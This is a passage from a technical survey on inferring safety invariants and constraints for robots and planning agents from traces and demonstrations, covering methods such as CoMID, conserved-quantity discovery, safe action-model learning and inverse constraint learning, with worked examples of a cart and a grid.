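Robots often need different limits in different situations. *CoMID* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a humanoid robot that raises an arm to keep its balance. In three safe runs, it raised the arm to 48, 52 and 55 degrees. Daikon would infer that the angle should never exceed 55, but if the runs took place on different floors, an angle of 53 might be unsafe on the floor where the robot raised its arm to 48.

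CoMID collects runs that end without a failure and divides each one into passes through the robot's control loop, in which the robot senses, decides and acts. It groups passes with similar sensor readings, then splits a group if the robot was executing different parts of its program. Two passes stay together if the program statements they share make up at least 80% of the statements that either one executed. CoMID then uses Daikon to infer invariants for each group and, while the robot is running, checks only those that fit the robot's current situation.

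Sensor noise can push a reading over a limit even when nothing is wrong. CoMID therefore infers each invariant five times, from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the passes in the group, and combines the results in a weighted vote. A violation counts more if the limit came from more of the data, because that limit is looser and noise is less likely to explain the violation. A satisfied limit counts more if it came from less of the data. The total ranges from −1 to 1.

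Qin and colleagues illustrate the vote with three limits on the arm's angle, of 52, 58 and 65 degrees, inferred from 20%, 50% and all of the passes. The angle exceeds all three limits on one pass, giving a vote of 1, and only the lowest on the next, giving −0.27. The average vote of 0.37 is below the alarm threshold of 0.65 for normally distributed noise, so CoMID treats both violations as noise.

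In practice, CoMID averages over five passes, which takes two to three seconds. Qin and colleagues consider this fast enough for slow robots. If each pass were one step, it would be too slow for the cart, because a cart at (7,3) is on the road two steps later. Because of the vote, a single state outside every learned limit no longer triggers an alarm. This prevents many false alarms, but CoMID no longer strictly rules out any state.

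Qin and colleagues tested the method on the humanoid robot and two drones, using 1,200 recorded runs, of which 340 were unsafe. They inferred the invariants from safe runs alone, whereas some other methods obtain violations by running deliberately faulty software. They then tested the invariants on the unsafe runs and on held-out safe runs. Depending on the scenario, CoMID's alarm rate was 8.6 to 28.2 percentage points higher than Daikon's on unsafe runs and 18.6 to 37.6 points lower on safe runs. Grouping by situation improved detection more on the drones, while the vote contributed more on the humanoid, which has more kinds of sensors and therefore more noise.

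An alarm at any time in an unsafe run counted as a detection, even if it came too late to help. Qin and colleagues therefore used CoMID to interrupt live runs. After an alarm, the humanoid stopped for two seconds and walked off in another direction, and a drone broke off its landing and tried again. Success rates rose by between 15.3% and 31.7%, and completed tasks took between 8.8% and 35.2% longer. The comparison runs without CoMID were the earlier recordings, so differences in conditions may explain part of the improvement.

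### Probabilistic invariants

*Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference* (Stein, Elbaum and colleagues, 2020) handles noise differently, by inferring how likely an outcome is in a given situation. The method starts with a prior probability for the outcome, taken from earlier runs or an engineer's judgment, and updates it with Bayes' rule.

In their worked example, a drone spends 30% of its time in the "target detected" phase according to earlier missions. In a short new trace, its speed was falling in one of the two records from that phase and in one of the three other records. The probability that the drone has detected a target, given that its speed is falling, is then

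(1/2 × 0.3) / (1/2 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.7) = 0.39.

The new trace alone would give an estimate of 0.5, because one of the two records with falling speed belongs to the phase. The prior keeps such a short trace from changing the estimate too much.

From 34 drone flights and 30 basic conditions, the method generated 72,347 invariants, far too many to read. Stein and colleagues therefore rank them by *surprise ratio*, the probability of an outcome in a given situation divided by its prior probability. In the top-ranked invariant, the outcome is that the drone's camera detects only part of a target. Its prior probability is 0.2%, but it occurs in 30% of the records where the drone may have found a target and is drifting slowly sideways. The researchers suggest that the drone should perhaps search more slowly.

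None of the ten highest-ranked drone invariants has a probability above 0.76, so none rules out a state. They can direct an engineer's attention to a problem, but a shield could not use them as limits. Stein and colleagues also had no list of correct answers to compare the results with, and judged them by interpretation, partly with help from a co-author who had developed the drone.

The second study used a driving simulator with 19 participants. One invariant, with probability 1, was that the throttle was off whenever the car was driving itself and had detected a pedestrian on the road. An engineer might want to make this a safety constraint, but in the log it is a regularity in the policy of this car's software. The analysis also found that the car turned sharply and accelerated when it came up behind a cyclist, which its designers had not known. The probabilities alone don't show that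 the designers should keep the first behaviour and examine the second.

### Conserved quantities

A template can only produce relations whose form someone thought of in advance, and physical systems often obey more complicated ones. A frictionless pendulum's total energy, which depends on the square of its speed and the cosine of its angle, stays constant. *Conserved quantities* like this help with safety because they limit where the system can go. Suppose a bob of 0.5 kg passes its lowest point at 2 m/s. Its kinetic energy there is ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1 joule. Raising the bob by h metres takes 0.5 × 9.81 × h joules, so it can rise at most 1/4.905 metres, or about 20 cm, and can't reach a shelf of glasses 30 cm above its lowest point.

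The algorithm in *AI Poincaré* (2020) finds conserved quantities from recorded trajectories without equations for the system. It relies on the fact that each conserved quantity confines a trajectory to a surface on which that quantity is constant, which removes one direction in which the state can move. For example, the state of a frictionless pendulum has two dimensions, angle and speed, but each swing traces a one-dimensional closed curve because energy is conserved.

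The algorithm counts the missing dimensions with a procedure called walk-pull. It moves a recorded state a short random distance, which usually takes it off the surface, and then uses a neural network trained on the data to pull it back. After many repetitions, the displacements lie along the surface, and the algorithm calculates what share of their variation lies in each direction. For the pendulum, nearly all the variation lies along the curve, so one dimension is missing and there is one conserved quantity.

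If the random steps are too short, noise hides the surface, and if they are too long, the curve bends enough to spread the displacements in both directions. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation for many step lengths and looks for an intermediate range in which some of the shares drop to nearly zero. The developers tested it on five physical systems. It can also search for a formula for each quantity.

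*Discovering Conservation Laws using Optimal Transport and Manifold Learning* (2022) compares whole trajectories instead. It treats each trajectory as a set of points and measures how far those points would have to move to match another trajectory's. For a pendulum released from different heights, arranging the trajectories by these distances produces a line, and each trajectory's position on the line corresponds to its energy.

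Both methods look for quantities that stay constant, which is more than safety requires. With friction, the pendulum gradually loses energy, but the 20 cm limit still holds. *AI Poincaré* partly addresses this problem by estimating how long a quantity stays approximately constant.

The problem is more serious if the agent has a motor. If the motor adds 0.1 joules on every swing, the pendulum has 1.5 joules after five swings and can rise to 30.6 cm, which is high enough to hit the glasses. Energy stayed constant in the records because every recorded swing followed the policy "leave the motor off", so for this agent constant energy was a regularity of that policy and not a law of the environment.

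If the motor can never add more than 0.1 joules per swing, a different limit holds whatever the agent does: the bob can rise at most (1 + 0.1n)/4.905 metres after n swings. A learner needs records of swings with the motor running to infer that limit.

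## Learning what actions do and proving invariants from it

The pendulum's records could not show whether constant energy was a law or a result of leaving the motor off. A learner that knows what each action does can settle such questions by proof. It first learns a model of the actions from traces. For each action, the model lists the *preconditions*, which must hold before an agent can take it, and the *effects*, which are its changes to the state. The learner then checks which statements every action preserves. If the model is correct, these statements hold for any agent, including agents that behave differently from the one in the log.

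### The proof for the cart

Two rules fit the cautious operator's log. The operator changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the cart then moves as many cells as its new speed. The log covers seven of the ten possible pairs of speed and speed change, because the operator never speeds up from 2 and so never drives at 3. The learner has to assume that the rules also apply to the other three pairs.

With that assumption, it can prove that x ≥ v(v+1)/2 is an inductive invariant. The table shows how each action changes the margin, x − v(v+1)/2.

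| Action | New state | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | (x + v + 1, v + 1) | 0 |
| Hold speed | (x + v, v) | +v |
| Brake (v ≥ 1) | (x + v − 1, v − 1) | +(2v − 1) |

The margin starts at 0 and never shrinks, so the statement holds in every reachable state. The proof covers speed 3 even though the log contains no entry at that speed.

The other two statements that fit the log fail the same check. Speeding up leads from (3,2) to (6,3), which breaks v ≤ 2, and holding speed leads from (9,1) to (10,1), which breaks x ≤ 9. The cart can reach both starting states, so neither statement is a law. We still need evidence of harm to decide which of the two is worth enforcing.

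### Strengthening a statement that fails the check

Like "not (3,3)", the true statement "a cart at speed 3 is at x = 6 or beyond" fails the check because of an unreachable state. The state (2,2) satisfies the statement, but speeding up from there leads to (5,3), which violates it.

The learner can exclude (2,2) by adding "a cart at speed 2 is at x = 3 or beyond". Speeding up can break this statement too, because it leads from (0,1) to (2,2), so the learner also adds "a cart at speed 1 is at x = 1 or beyond". Every action now preserves the three statements together. They exclude exactly the ten unreachable states, six at speed 3, three at speed 2 and one at speed 1, so the learner has rediscovered x ≥ v(v+1)/2 one speed at a time.

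A program can automate this search, but it needs to generalise from each state that causes trouble, in this case from (2,2) to all states with speed 2 and x below 3. Excluding states one at a time would take too long in a large system and would never finish in an infinite one.

### Mutex groups

Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, usually describe the world with facts that are either true or false. In the common planning language STRIPS, an action is defined by its preconditions, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. Suppose a kitchen robot has one gripper, and a carton of milk can be on the counter, in the fridge or in the gripper. Picking up the milk from the counter requires the milk to be there and the gripper to be empty. It makes both facts false and makes "the gripper holds the milk" true.

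A *mutex group* (from "mutually exclusive") is a set of facts of which at most one can be true at a time. The three facts about where the milk is form such a group, and a planner can prove this by counting. Exactly one is true at the start. Every action that makes one of them true requires another to be true beforehand and makes that other one false, so the number of true facts stays at 1.

Mutex groups can rule out a large share of the conceivable states. Five items with three places each give 15 facts and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. One mutex group per item leaves 4⁵ = 1,024 of these, since each item is in one of three places or in none. Adding a group for the gripper, which holds at most one item, leaves 648.

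Most of the excluded states are impossible rather than dangerous, but a mutex group can also express a safety property that a machine's design enforces. If a microwave starts only with its door closed, and opening the door stops it, then "running" and "door open" form a mutex group.

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) describes how the planner Fast Downward derives such groups. Fast Downward works out which facts and actions are reachable from an initial state, then searches for invariants among them. The initial state need not be the robot's real one, as long as the robot's current state is reachable from it.

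### Finding mutex groups in sparse traces

Fast Downward needs a finished model, and learning one from traces is harder if the traces omit objects that an action affects. A STRIPS action's arguments must include every object whose facts it changes, so a move needs both the cell the robot leaves and the cell it enters. A real log is more likely to contain only the destination.

Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, showed that a trace can omit an object if the state determines which object it is. For example, a trace need not name the cell a robot leaves, because the robot is always in exactly one cell and a learner can work out which one from the state. The researchers point out that this works only because of that invariant. Their algorithm, SYNTH, needs records of the states, covering every kind of fact the model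 uses.

Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, removed much of this requirement by testing possible mutex groups directly against the traces. Each candidate, which they call a *mutex feature*, is a guess at a kind of unrecorded fact, together with the actions that make it true and the actions that make it false. For example, when a robot moves to a cell, "the robot is at this cell" becomes true for the new cell and false for the previous one, whatever that cell was.

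A mutex feature has to pass two tests:

- Following the traces must never make the same fact both true and false in the same state.
- Two facts that the feature treats as alternatives must never be true together.

The tests also assume that no action makes a fact true that is already true, or false that is already false.

Suppose a log contains the actions "pick up the milk", "put down" and "pick up the eggs", but no states. One candidate is that picking up an item makes "held" true for it and nothing makes "held" false. This fails the second test because the robot would be holding both the milk and the eggs at the end. The candidate passes if putting an item down makes "held" false for it. The learner can then infer that the robot put down the milk, although the "put down" entry doesn't include the item.

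Passing the tests doesn't prove that a candidate is right. Suppose the robot in the log always picks up an item, moves once, puts the item down and picks up the next one without moving. The wrong candidate "picking up makes it true, and moving makes it false" passes both tests on this log. It would fail if the robot picked up the milk, put it down and picked up the eggs without moving, because both items would then count as held. The learned model can therefore contain policy regularities, just as Daikon's output can.

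SIFT+, the algorithm for traces without any record of the state, repeats two steps. It tests candidates that involve only known objects, then uses the successful ones to fill in missing objects, which allow it to form new candidates. In a domain where a robot arm stacks blocks, it first learns which block the arm holds. It can then work out which block each "stack" action places, and from this it learns which block rests on which.

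A second version, SYNTH+, also uses any facts recorded in the log. If actions are logged only as "right", "up", "pick up" and "put down", SYNTH+ can learn the delivery domain from the robot's position, the map and the items in the robot's own cell, provided no cell contains more than one item.

Gösgens and colleagues prove that some set of traces is enough to learn a model equivalent to the true one if two further conditions hold. The omitted objects must not depend on one another in a circle, so that the algorithm can recover them in order. The robot must also be able to return to the start from every state it can reach. Irreversible harm, such as breaking a plate, violates the second condition. Even the cart violates it, because it never moves backward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the algorithm also learned some domains that don't satisfy it.

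In 14 standard planning domains, SIFT+ learned from traces that named, on average, 55% of the objects in the full actions. Each learned model correctly classified all 48 test traces from a different problem in the same domain, 24 of them valid and 24 with an impossible last action. SYNTH+ achieved the same result in three settings where SIFT+ could not learn the domain. Learning took between two seconds and about 31 hours.

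These conditions favoured the algorithms. The researchers removed only objects that the algorithms could recover, and they generated the traces by breadth-first search, which tries every action from a state before going deeper. A log of ordinary behaviour would cover much less.

### Safe action models

A learned model can err by allowing an action that fails in reality or by ruling out one that would have worked. Safe action-model learning prevents the first error but makes the second more common. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) began this line of work. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as *safe* if every action it allows in a state is possible there in reality and has exactly the predicted result.

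The method compares all the states in which an agent took a given action. Any fact that was the same in all of them becomes a precondition, and any fact that changed at least once after the action becomes an effect. Suppose the robot has picked up the milk from the counter twice, once with the fridge open and once with it closed, but both times with the lights on. The learned model requires the milk to be on the counter, the gripper to be empty and the lights to be on.

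The proof that such a model is safe has two steps.

1. The action is possible. Every real precondition held each time the agent took the action, so the method kept it. Any state that satisfies the learned preconditions therefore satisfies the real ones.
2. The result is as predicted. If the log shows a real effect changing the state at least once, the model includes it. If the log never shows the change, the fact must already have had its final value every time, so the method made that value a precondition. The fact then stays the same in both the model and reality. The model also contains no false effects, because only the action could have caused the changes in the log.

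Since each step of a plan leads to the predicted state, the next step is possible too, and the whole plan works.

The proof assumes that actions always have the same result in the same state and that the log records every fact correctly. If the robot can lift only cartons under 2 kg, but the log doesn't record weight, the first step fails because a real precondition is missing from the list.

"Safe" here means only that a plan has the predicted result, so a plan that drives the cart onto the road can be safe in this sense. But if a planner rejects every plan that passes through a harmful state in the model, the guarantee means the real execution will avoid that state too.

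How often the model wrongly rules out a step depends on how many unnecessary preconditions remain, and the false-alarm bound for the elimination method applies here too. With A actions and F facts, there are n = 2AF candidate preconditions, because each action might require each fact to be true or to be false. After (1/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) independent traces, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model rules out a step in at most a share ε of future traces from the same source. For the remaining tasks, a planner can find at least the plan the demonstrator would have used. The words "probably approximately complete" in Stern and Juba's title refer to a guarantee of this kind.

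A kitchen with 10 items and 4 places has 80 actions (picking up or putting down each item at each place) and 51 facts, so n = 8,160. With ε and δ both at 5%, the learner needs about 113,000 traces. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) covers *lifted* models, which reduce this number because the learner needs only one rule for picking up any item from any place and one for putting any item down at any place. Each rule involves only three facts: whether the item is at that place, whether the gripper holds it and whether the gripper is empty. This gives n = 12 and about 227 traces. But the learner has to assume that all items behave alike, which is wrong if one is too heavy to lift.

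As before, the bound doesn't cover a new agent. For example, an agent that needs to pick up the milk in the dark every night could never do so under the learned model.

Actions whose effects depend on circumstances are harder to learn. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. They prove that a learner may need exponentially many traces if nothing limits how many facts an effect can depend on. If a reaction occurred only under one particular combination of 20 yes-or-no facts, a log could include all 1,048,575 other combinations and contain no example of the reaction.

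Their algorithm therefore requires an engineer to set a maximum number of facts per condition, and it assumes that each effect has only one condition. Suppose the only patient known to have reacted had the rare blood type and was over 60, and the data have ruled out every other explanation. The algorithm allows the medicine for patients with neither trait, for whom it predicts no reaction, and for patients with both, for whom it predicts one. A planner can then avoid giving the medicine to the second group. The algorithm can't predict the result for patients with only one trait, so it forbids the medicine for all of them, even though it would be harmless for some. In tests on standard planning domains, the learned models solved most problems in most domains.

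Because of this caution, a safe model learned from the cautious operator's log would never allow the cart to speed up from 2, so a learner could prove v ≤ 2. This bound holds for an agent that takes only the actions the model allows, but it is not a law of the environment.

To prove a law, the learner instead needs a model that errs by allowing too much. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, call a model *complete* if it contains a plan for every goal that is achievable in reality. If a complete model contains no plan that leads to a harmful state, no such plan exists in reality. But many of a complete model's plans will fail when an agent tries them, so the learner also needs a safe model to choose what to do.

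### Using invariants to correct perception

Invariants can also help a robot work out which state it is in. Azran and Keren study robots that use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether each fact is true. These robots usually accept every answer and plan from the resulting state. That state may be impossible, for example if the answers place the milk both on the counter and in the fridge.

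Their method uses the probability of each answer instead. Suppose the vision-language model gives a probability of 40% that the milk is on the counter, 70% that it is in the fridge and 90% that the fridge door is open. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives every combination a probability. If the milk must be in exactly one of the two places, 46% of the total probability belongs to impossible states. Setting these to zero and rescaling the rest gives 70% for "in the fridge, door open", 20% for "on the counter, door open" and 10% in total for the two states with the door closed.

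The robot then collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold and looks for a plan that works from all of them. With a threshold of 80%, it would plan for the first two states.

In the planning tests, the method lowered the threshold whenever no plan worked from all the collected states. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the vision-language model, this raised the success rate from 16.7% to 32.6% in a block-stacking domain and from 70.7% to 80.0% in a domain where a robot sorts groceries.

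This improvement depended on the mutex groups. When the researchers used only groups that don't overlap, the success rates fell to 16.2% and 73.2%. But mutex groups do little for a robot that plans from a single guess. Forcing GPT-4.1's best guess to satisfy them raised the share of correct guesses in the grocery domain only from 29% to 34%, and with some other models it lowered the share in the block-stacking domain. Mutex groups also can't make up for very poor perception. With the two weakest vision-language models, the success rate in the grocery domain stayed at about 10%.

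### Where the model is wrong

Azran and Keren took their mutex groups from hand-written models, and even these can be wrong about the world. The model of the grocery domain has no fact for an item being on the floor, so once an item falls there, every state the robot considers is wrong. In a third domain, a simulated household, Fast Downward found no useful groups and the researchers wrote their own. One natural candidate, that an object is in at most one place, was false because a pan can sit on several stove burners at once. A robot that relied on this rule would have ruled out the true state.

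A proof can't reveal errors of this kind, because it uses only the model. Similarly, *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, notes that shields' guarantees depend on a valid description of how the environment behaves.

Correctly predicting that a plan is unsafe does not prevent a violation if the agent has no safe alternative. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tests a planner that enforces safety inside a learned model. Between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation. Most of these violations came after a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe, a case for which the planner had no fallback. The tests covered only two tasks, with 30 episodes per configuration.

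An engineer can limit the damage from a wrong model by checking which parts of it each proof uses. The proof of x ≥ v(v+1)/2 assumes that the cart gains at most one unit of speed per step. It doesn't depend on working brakes, since a cart that fails to slow down holds its speed. The formula for the safe set, x + v(v−1)/2 ≤ 9, does depend on them. If the brakes fail at (8,2), which the formula classifies as safe, the cart rolls to (10,2). After a brake repair, the engineer therefore needs to retest the second formula but can keep the first.

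## Inferring constraints from what careful agents avoid

A model of the cart's actions shows that neither v ≤ 2 nor x ≤ 9 is a law, but it gives no reason to enforce one rather than the other. Inverse constraint learning tries to infer which to enforce from the operator's choices. If an operator who wants a reward passes up a more rewarding path, something on that path is probably forbidden.

Suppose the operator earns a bonus for every cell the cart covers. If the operator still stops at x = 9 on every trip, they forgo the bonus for the cells beyond, which suggests that those cells are off limits. Avoiding speed 3 is only weak evidence that this speed is off limits, even if the operator is in a hurry, because it adds just one step per trip. The cart reaches x = 9 in five steps by driving through (6,3) and in six by staying at speed 2.

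### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the demonstrator chooses better-paid paths more often, but not always. The probability of a path is

P(path) = e^(βR) / Z,

where R is the path's total reward, β measures how closely the demonstrator pursues reward, and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted paths. Forbidding a cell removes the paths through it, which lowers Z and makes every remaining path more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any path that a demonstrator took.

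In the grid below, someone walks from S to G, moving one cell horizontally or vertically at a time.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | M | **G** |
| D | E | F |

Each step has a reward of −1, and β is 1. To keep the example small, we consider only the seven routes that take at most four steps and never enter a cell twice. The direct route through M takes two steps and has a probability of 55%. The other six take four steps and have a probability of 7.5% each. Suppose the demonstrator walks over the top, through A, B and C.

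| Forbidden cell | Probability removed | Probability of the demonstrated route afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 7.5% |
| D or F | 15% | 8.8% |
| E | 22% | 9.6% |
| M | 85% | 50% |

M is the most likely constraint because the most tempting route goes through it. If the demonstrator cared less about distance (β = 0.1), forbidding M would raise the probability of the demonstrated route only from 13.8% to 50%.

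Once M is forbidden, only the routes over the top and along the bottom remain. If the demonstrator goes over the top on all ten trips, chance is a poor explanation, because a demonstrator equally likely to take either route would do this only about 0.1% of the time. But forbidding D, E, F or all three would explain the trips equally well, because each option blocks the bottom route.

Scobee and Sastry point out that, if every combination of constraints is a candidate, the best fit is always to forbid everything the demonstrators did not do. They avoid this by forbidding one state, action or feature at a time and stopping when the next one hardly improves the match between predicted and observed paths. After two additions, this greedy search is guaranteed to remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove, and after any number of additions, at least about 63% of what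 the best set of the same size would remove.

In a test on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the constraints the method found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. This kind of learner finds only constraints that change what demonstrators do. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so they would rarely have moved up and to the left even without the ban.

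Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square, and they first recorded people crossing the same space without the obstacle to find out what the walkers wanted. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three cells where there was nothing to avoid.

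A constraint in this sense can be a law of the environment or a safety constraint. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never exceed 4 m/s² because of its engine. The learner can't distinguish these two kinds of limit using only the driving data. An engineer can separate them by first learning what the car's actions do, which accounts for the engine's limit and leaves only limits the driver could have broken.

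The method also treats every constraint as absolute, so a single demonstration that breaks a constraint rules it out. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same kind of grid to learn soft constraints, which an agent may break for a penalty.

### A game between policies and constraints

Adding up all possible paths is feasible on a small grid but not for a robot with continuous movements. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapts the same likelihood to larger problems. Kim and colleagues replace the likelihood with a game between two programs, in which one chooses policies and the other chooses constraints, each based on what the other has done so far.

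Let J(π, r) be the total reward that policy π earns, and J(π, c) the total cost it incurs under constraint c. For each task k, with known reward r_k, the learner has traces from an expert policy π_k^E. The game alternates between two problems:

- **Inner problem.** For each task, find the policy π_k that maximises J(π_k, r_k) while keeping J(π_k, c) within a set limit.
- **Outer problem.** Find the constraint c that maximises the average of J(π_k, c) − J(π_k^E, c) over all tasks and all the learner's policies so far.

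The outer problem is to find a constraint that makes the learner's policies as costly as possible compared with the experts'. On the small grid, the first inner problem has no constraint, so the learner walks straight through M. The expert never enters M, so solving the outer problem assigns a cost to M. In the next round, the learner has to go around M.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the learned constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the expert and is almost as safe. They do not prove that the method finds the true constraint. The result holds even if the expert is not optimal, but only if the true constraint belongs to the candidate language.

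They tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In one test the expert obeyed a speed limit, and in the other it stayed on one side of a line. When the candidate constraints were all linear limits on speed or position, the learned limit converged to the true one in both tests. Adding random noise to the expert's actions made the learned limits inexact, but the resulting policies still got more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe.

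### Why one task is not enough

Many learning programs reward a policy for acting somewhat randomly, so that it explores. Such a policy occasionally enters every cell of the small grid, including D, E and F. The expert on the top route never enters those three cells, so the outer problem assigns costs to them as well. The learned constraint then forbids the whole bottom row, although only M is dangerous.

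A second task can correct this. Suppose another expert has to get from D to F and walks straight through E. Kim's multi-task version considers only constraints that none of the experts violates, so after this trip D, E and F are no longer forbidden. M stays forbidden because the first expert had a reason to cross it and did not.

For the cart, an urgent delivery would have the same effect. An operator with a strong reason to save one step would drive through (6,3) and show that speed 3 is sometimes safe.

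Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated maze where an ant could walk through walls for a penalty. With data from one task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and averaging them did not help, because each contained its own false walls. When the learner used all ten tasks together, it recovered approximately the whole maze.

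Identifying a constraint everywhere takes far more data. Kim and colleagues show that a learner can do this with one expert policy for every combination of state and action, provided that none of these policies is a mixture of the others and that the constraint lowers the reward every expert can earn. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that means 81 × 8 = 648 different experts.

They consider this goal unnecessary, because an agent needs to know the constraint only where its tasks might take it. If tasks come independently from a fixed distribution, the number of example tasks the learner needs grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate constraints, but quadratically with episode length. The guarantee covers the average new task, so an unusual task may still lead the agent into a forbidden state that no expert had reason to approach.

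### When the demonstrators' goals are unknown

Both methods above require knowing the demonstrators' rewards. Recordings of human drivers, for example, rarely show where each driver was going or how much of a hurry they were in. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen et al., 2023) presents CoCoRL, which needs only demonstrations known to be safe.

CoCoRL describes each demonstrator's behaviour by a list of averages. Suppose one driver spends an average of 8 seconds per trip above 50 km/h and never comes within 10 metres of the car ahead. Another never drives that fast but spends an average of 6 seconds per trip within 10 metres. If both respect a limit on some weighted sum of these two times, so does a policy halfway between them, which averages 4 seconds above 50 km/h and 3 seconds within 10 metres. CoCoRL therefore allows every policy whose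 averages lie in the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' averages, the smallest convex set that contains them.

The hull contains averages of behaviour rather than positions on the road. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another on the right, the point halfway between them may be the tree. CoCoRL allows a policy that goes left on half its trips and right on the other half. This works only if an engineer chooses features that measure the harm, such as the number of collisions. If position were the only feature, driving into the tree would have the same average as alternating between sides.

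With suitable features and exact averages, every policy in the hull is safe, even if the demonstrators drove badly in other respects. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. Like the closure for states, the hull for policies contains only what every possible constraint would allow.

The inferred constraints may still exclude much safe behavior. Lindner and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of reward shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but only under additional assumptions: the new tasks resemble the demonstrators' tasks, the rewards are linear in the same features, and the demonstrators pursue those rewards at least approximately well.

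Lindner and colleagues show that replacing constraints with a single learned penalty for unsafe behaviour, added to the reward of each new task, can fail even if the learner knows every reward. Suppose a rule allows drivers to use a shortcut on at most half of their trips. The best policy under the rule is to use it exactly half the time. Any reward function that makes this policy optimal must value the two routes equally, so it would also make using the shortcut on every trip optimal.

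They tested CoCoRL at a four-way intersection in a driving simulator. In one test, the learner saw only cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight. In another, it learned among defensive drivers and then had to drive among aggressive ones. CoCoRL's policies were safe in both tests and performed well after about 200 demonstrations. With fewer, the program occasionally failed to find a policy in the hull, and the car then waited in front of the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. The policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

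Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay what experts have already done, so the learner may perform very badly on a new task. This is true if the features record every state and action separately. In simple grids, CoCoRL did no better than choosing the best of the demonstrated policies, unless the environment changed. The objection is weaker with broader features, because a policy can match the demonstrators' average feature values without copying any of their routes. In the driving test, CoCoRL learned to drive straight ahead from demonstrations that only included turns.

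### Failure set or backward reachable tube

Safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the failure set from the BRT. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the BRT.

The proof follows the first round of Kim's game. The learner has no constraint yet and acts randomly enough to visit every state. The expert also acts randomly but never fails, so it visits every state outside the BRT and none inside. A classifier then learns to tell the learner's states from the expert's. Its best possible score for a state s is

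c(s) = log(ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s)),

where ρ is how often each policy visits the state. At (8,2), both frequencies are positive and the score is finite. At (9,2), the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite. The states with an infinite score are exactly the BRT.

The proof depends on the expert covering the whole safe set. For the cautious operator, (6,3) would also get an infinite score, because the operator never drives at speed 3. The rewards do not help, since they affect how often a policy visits a state but not whether it ever does. States that even the learner can't reach, such as (2,3), get no meaningful score.

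One expert will rarely cover the whole safe set, but experts with different tasks may do so together. Qadri and colleagues tested this with agile and sluggish versions of a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle while disturbances pushed it around. The agile version could adjust its speed and turn more than twice as sharply as the sluggish one. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starting points and goals, ran Kim's method, and calculated the true BRT separately with a numerical solver.

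The learned constraints resembled the true BRTs. For the agile car, the BRT was barely larger than the obstacle, but for the sluggish car it also included a region where the car could no longer turn away in time. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations covered poorly. They suggest that researchers often mistake the learned constraint for the failure set because they usually test on agile systems, where the two sets are almost the same.

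### Moving a constraint to another machine

Since the BRT depends on the machine, a constraint learned from one machine may be wrong for another. For a cart that can change its speed by up to 2 in one step, only (9,3) is doomed, so a constraint learned from the ordinary cart would cause false alarms at (9,2), (7,3) and (8,3).

In the opposite direction, the result depends on how the agent uses the constraint. A constraint learned from the cart with strong brakes forbids only the road and (9,3). There are two ways to apply it to the cart with weak brakes:

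- **Full planning.** The agent considers complete trips and rejects any that eventually enters a forbidden state. It will not enter (7,3), because every continuation with weak brakes leads to the road. The same holds for the other doomed states, so the agent avoids exactly the right set.
- **One-step blocking.** A shield rejects an action only if the very next state is forbidden. From (4,2), it allows the cart to speed up to (7,3), which is not on the list. From there it allows braking to (9,2). At (9,2), every action leads onto the road, so the shield has nothing left to allow.

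Qadri and colleagues analyse full planning and agree that moving a constraint from a perfectly agile machine to a less agile one causes no problem. But they also claim that moving it from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one makes the agent too cautious. The cart is a counterexample, because the version with strong brakes is moderately agile and full planning adds no false alarms. In general, a sluggish machine outside its own BRT can stay outside it forever, so it also avoids the moderately agile machine's smaller BRT.

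Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning constraints from several machines and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. For the two carts, this leaves the road and (9,3). Adding a third cart that can stop instantly would eliminate (9,3) too.

### Simulating better-paid alternatives

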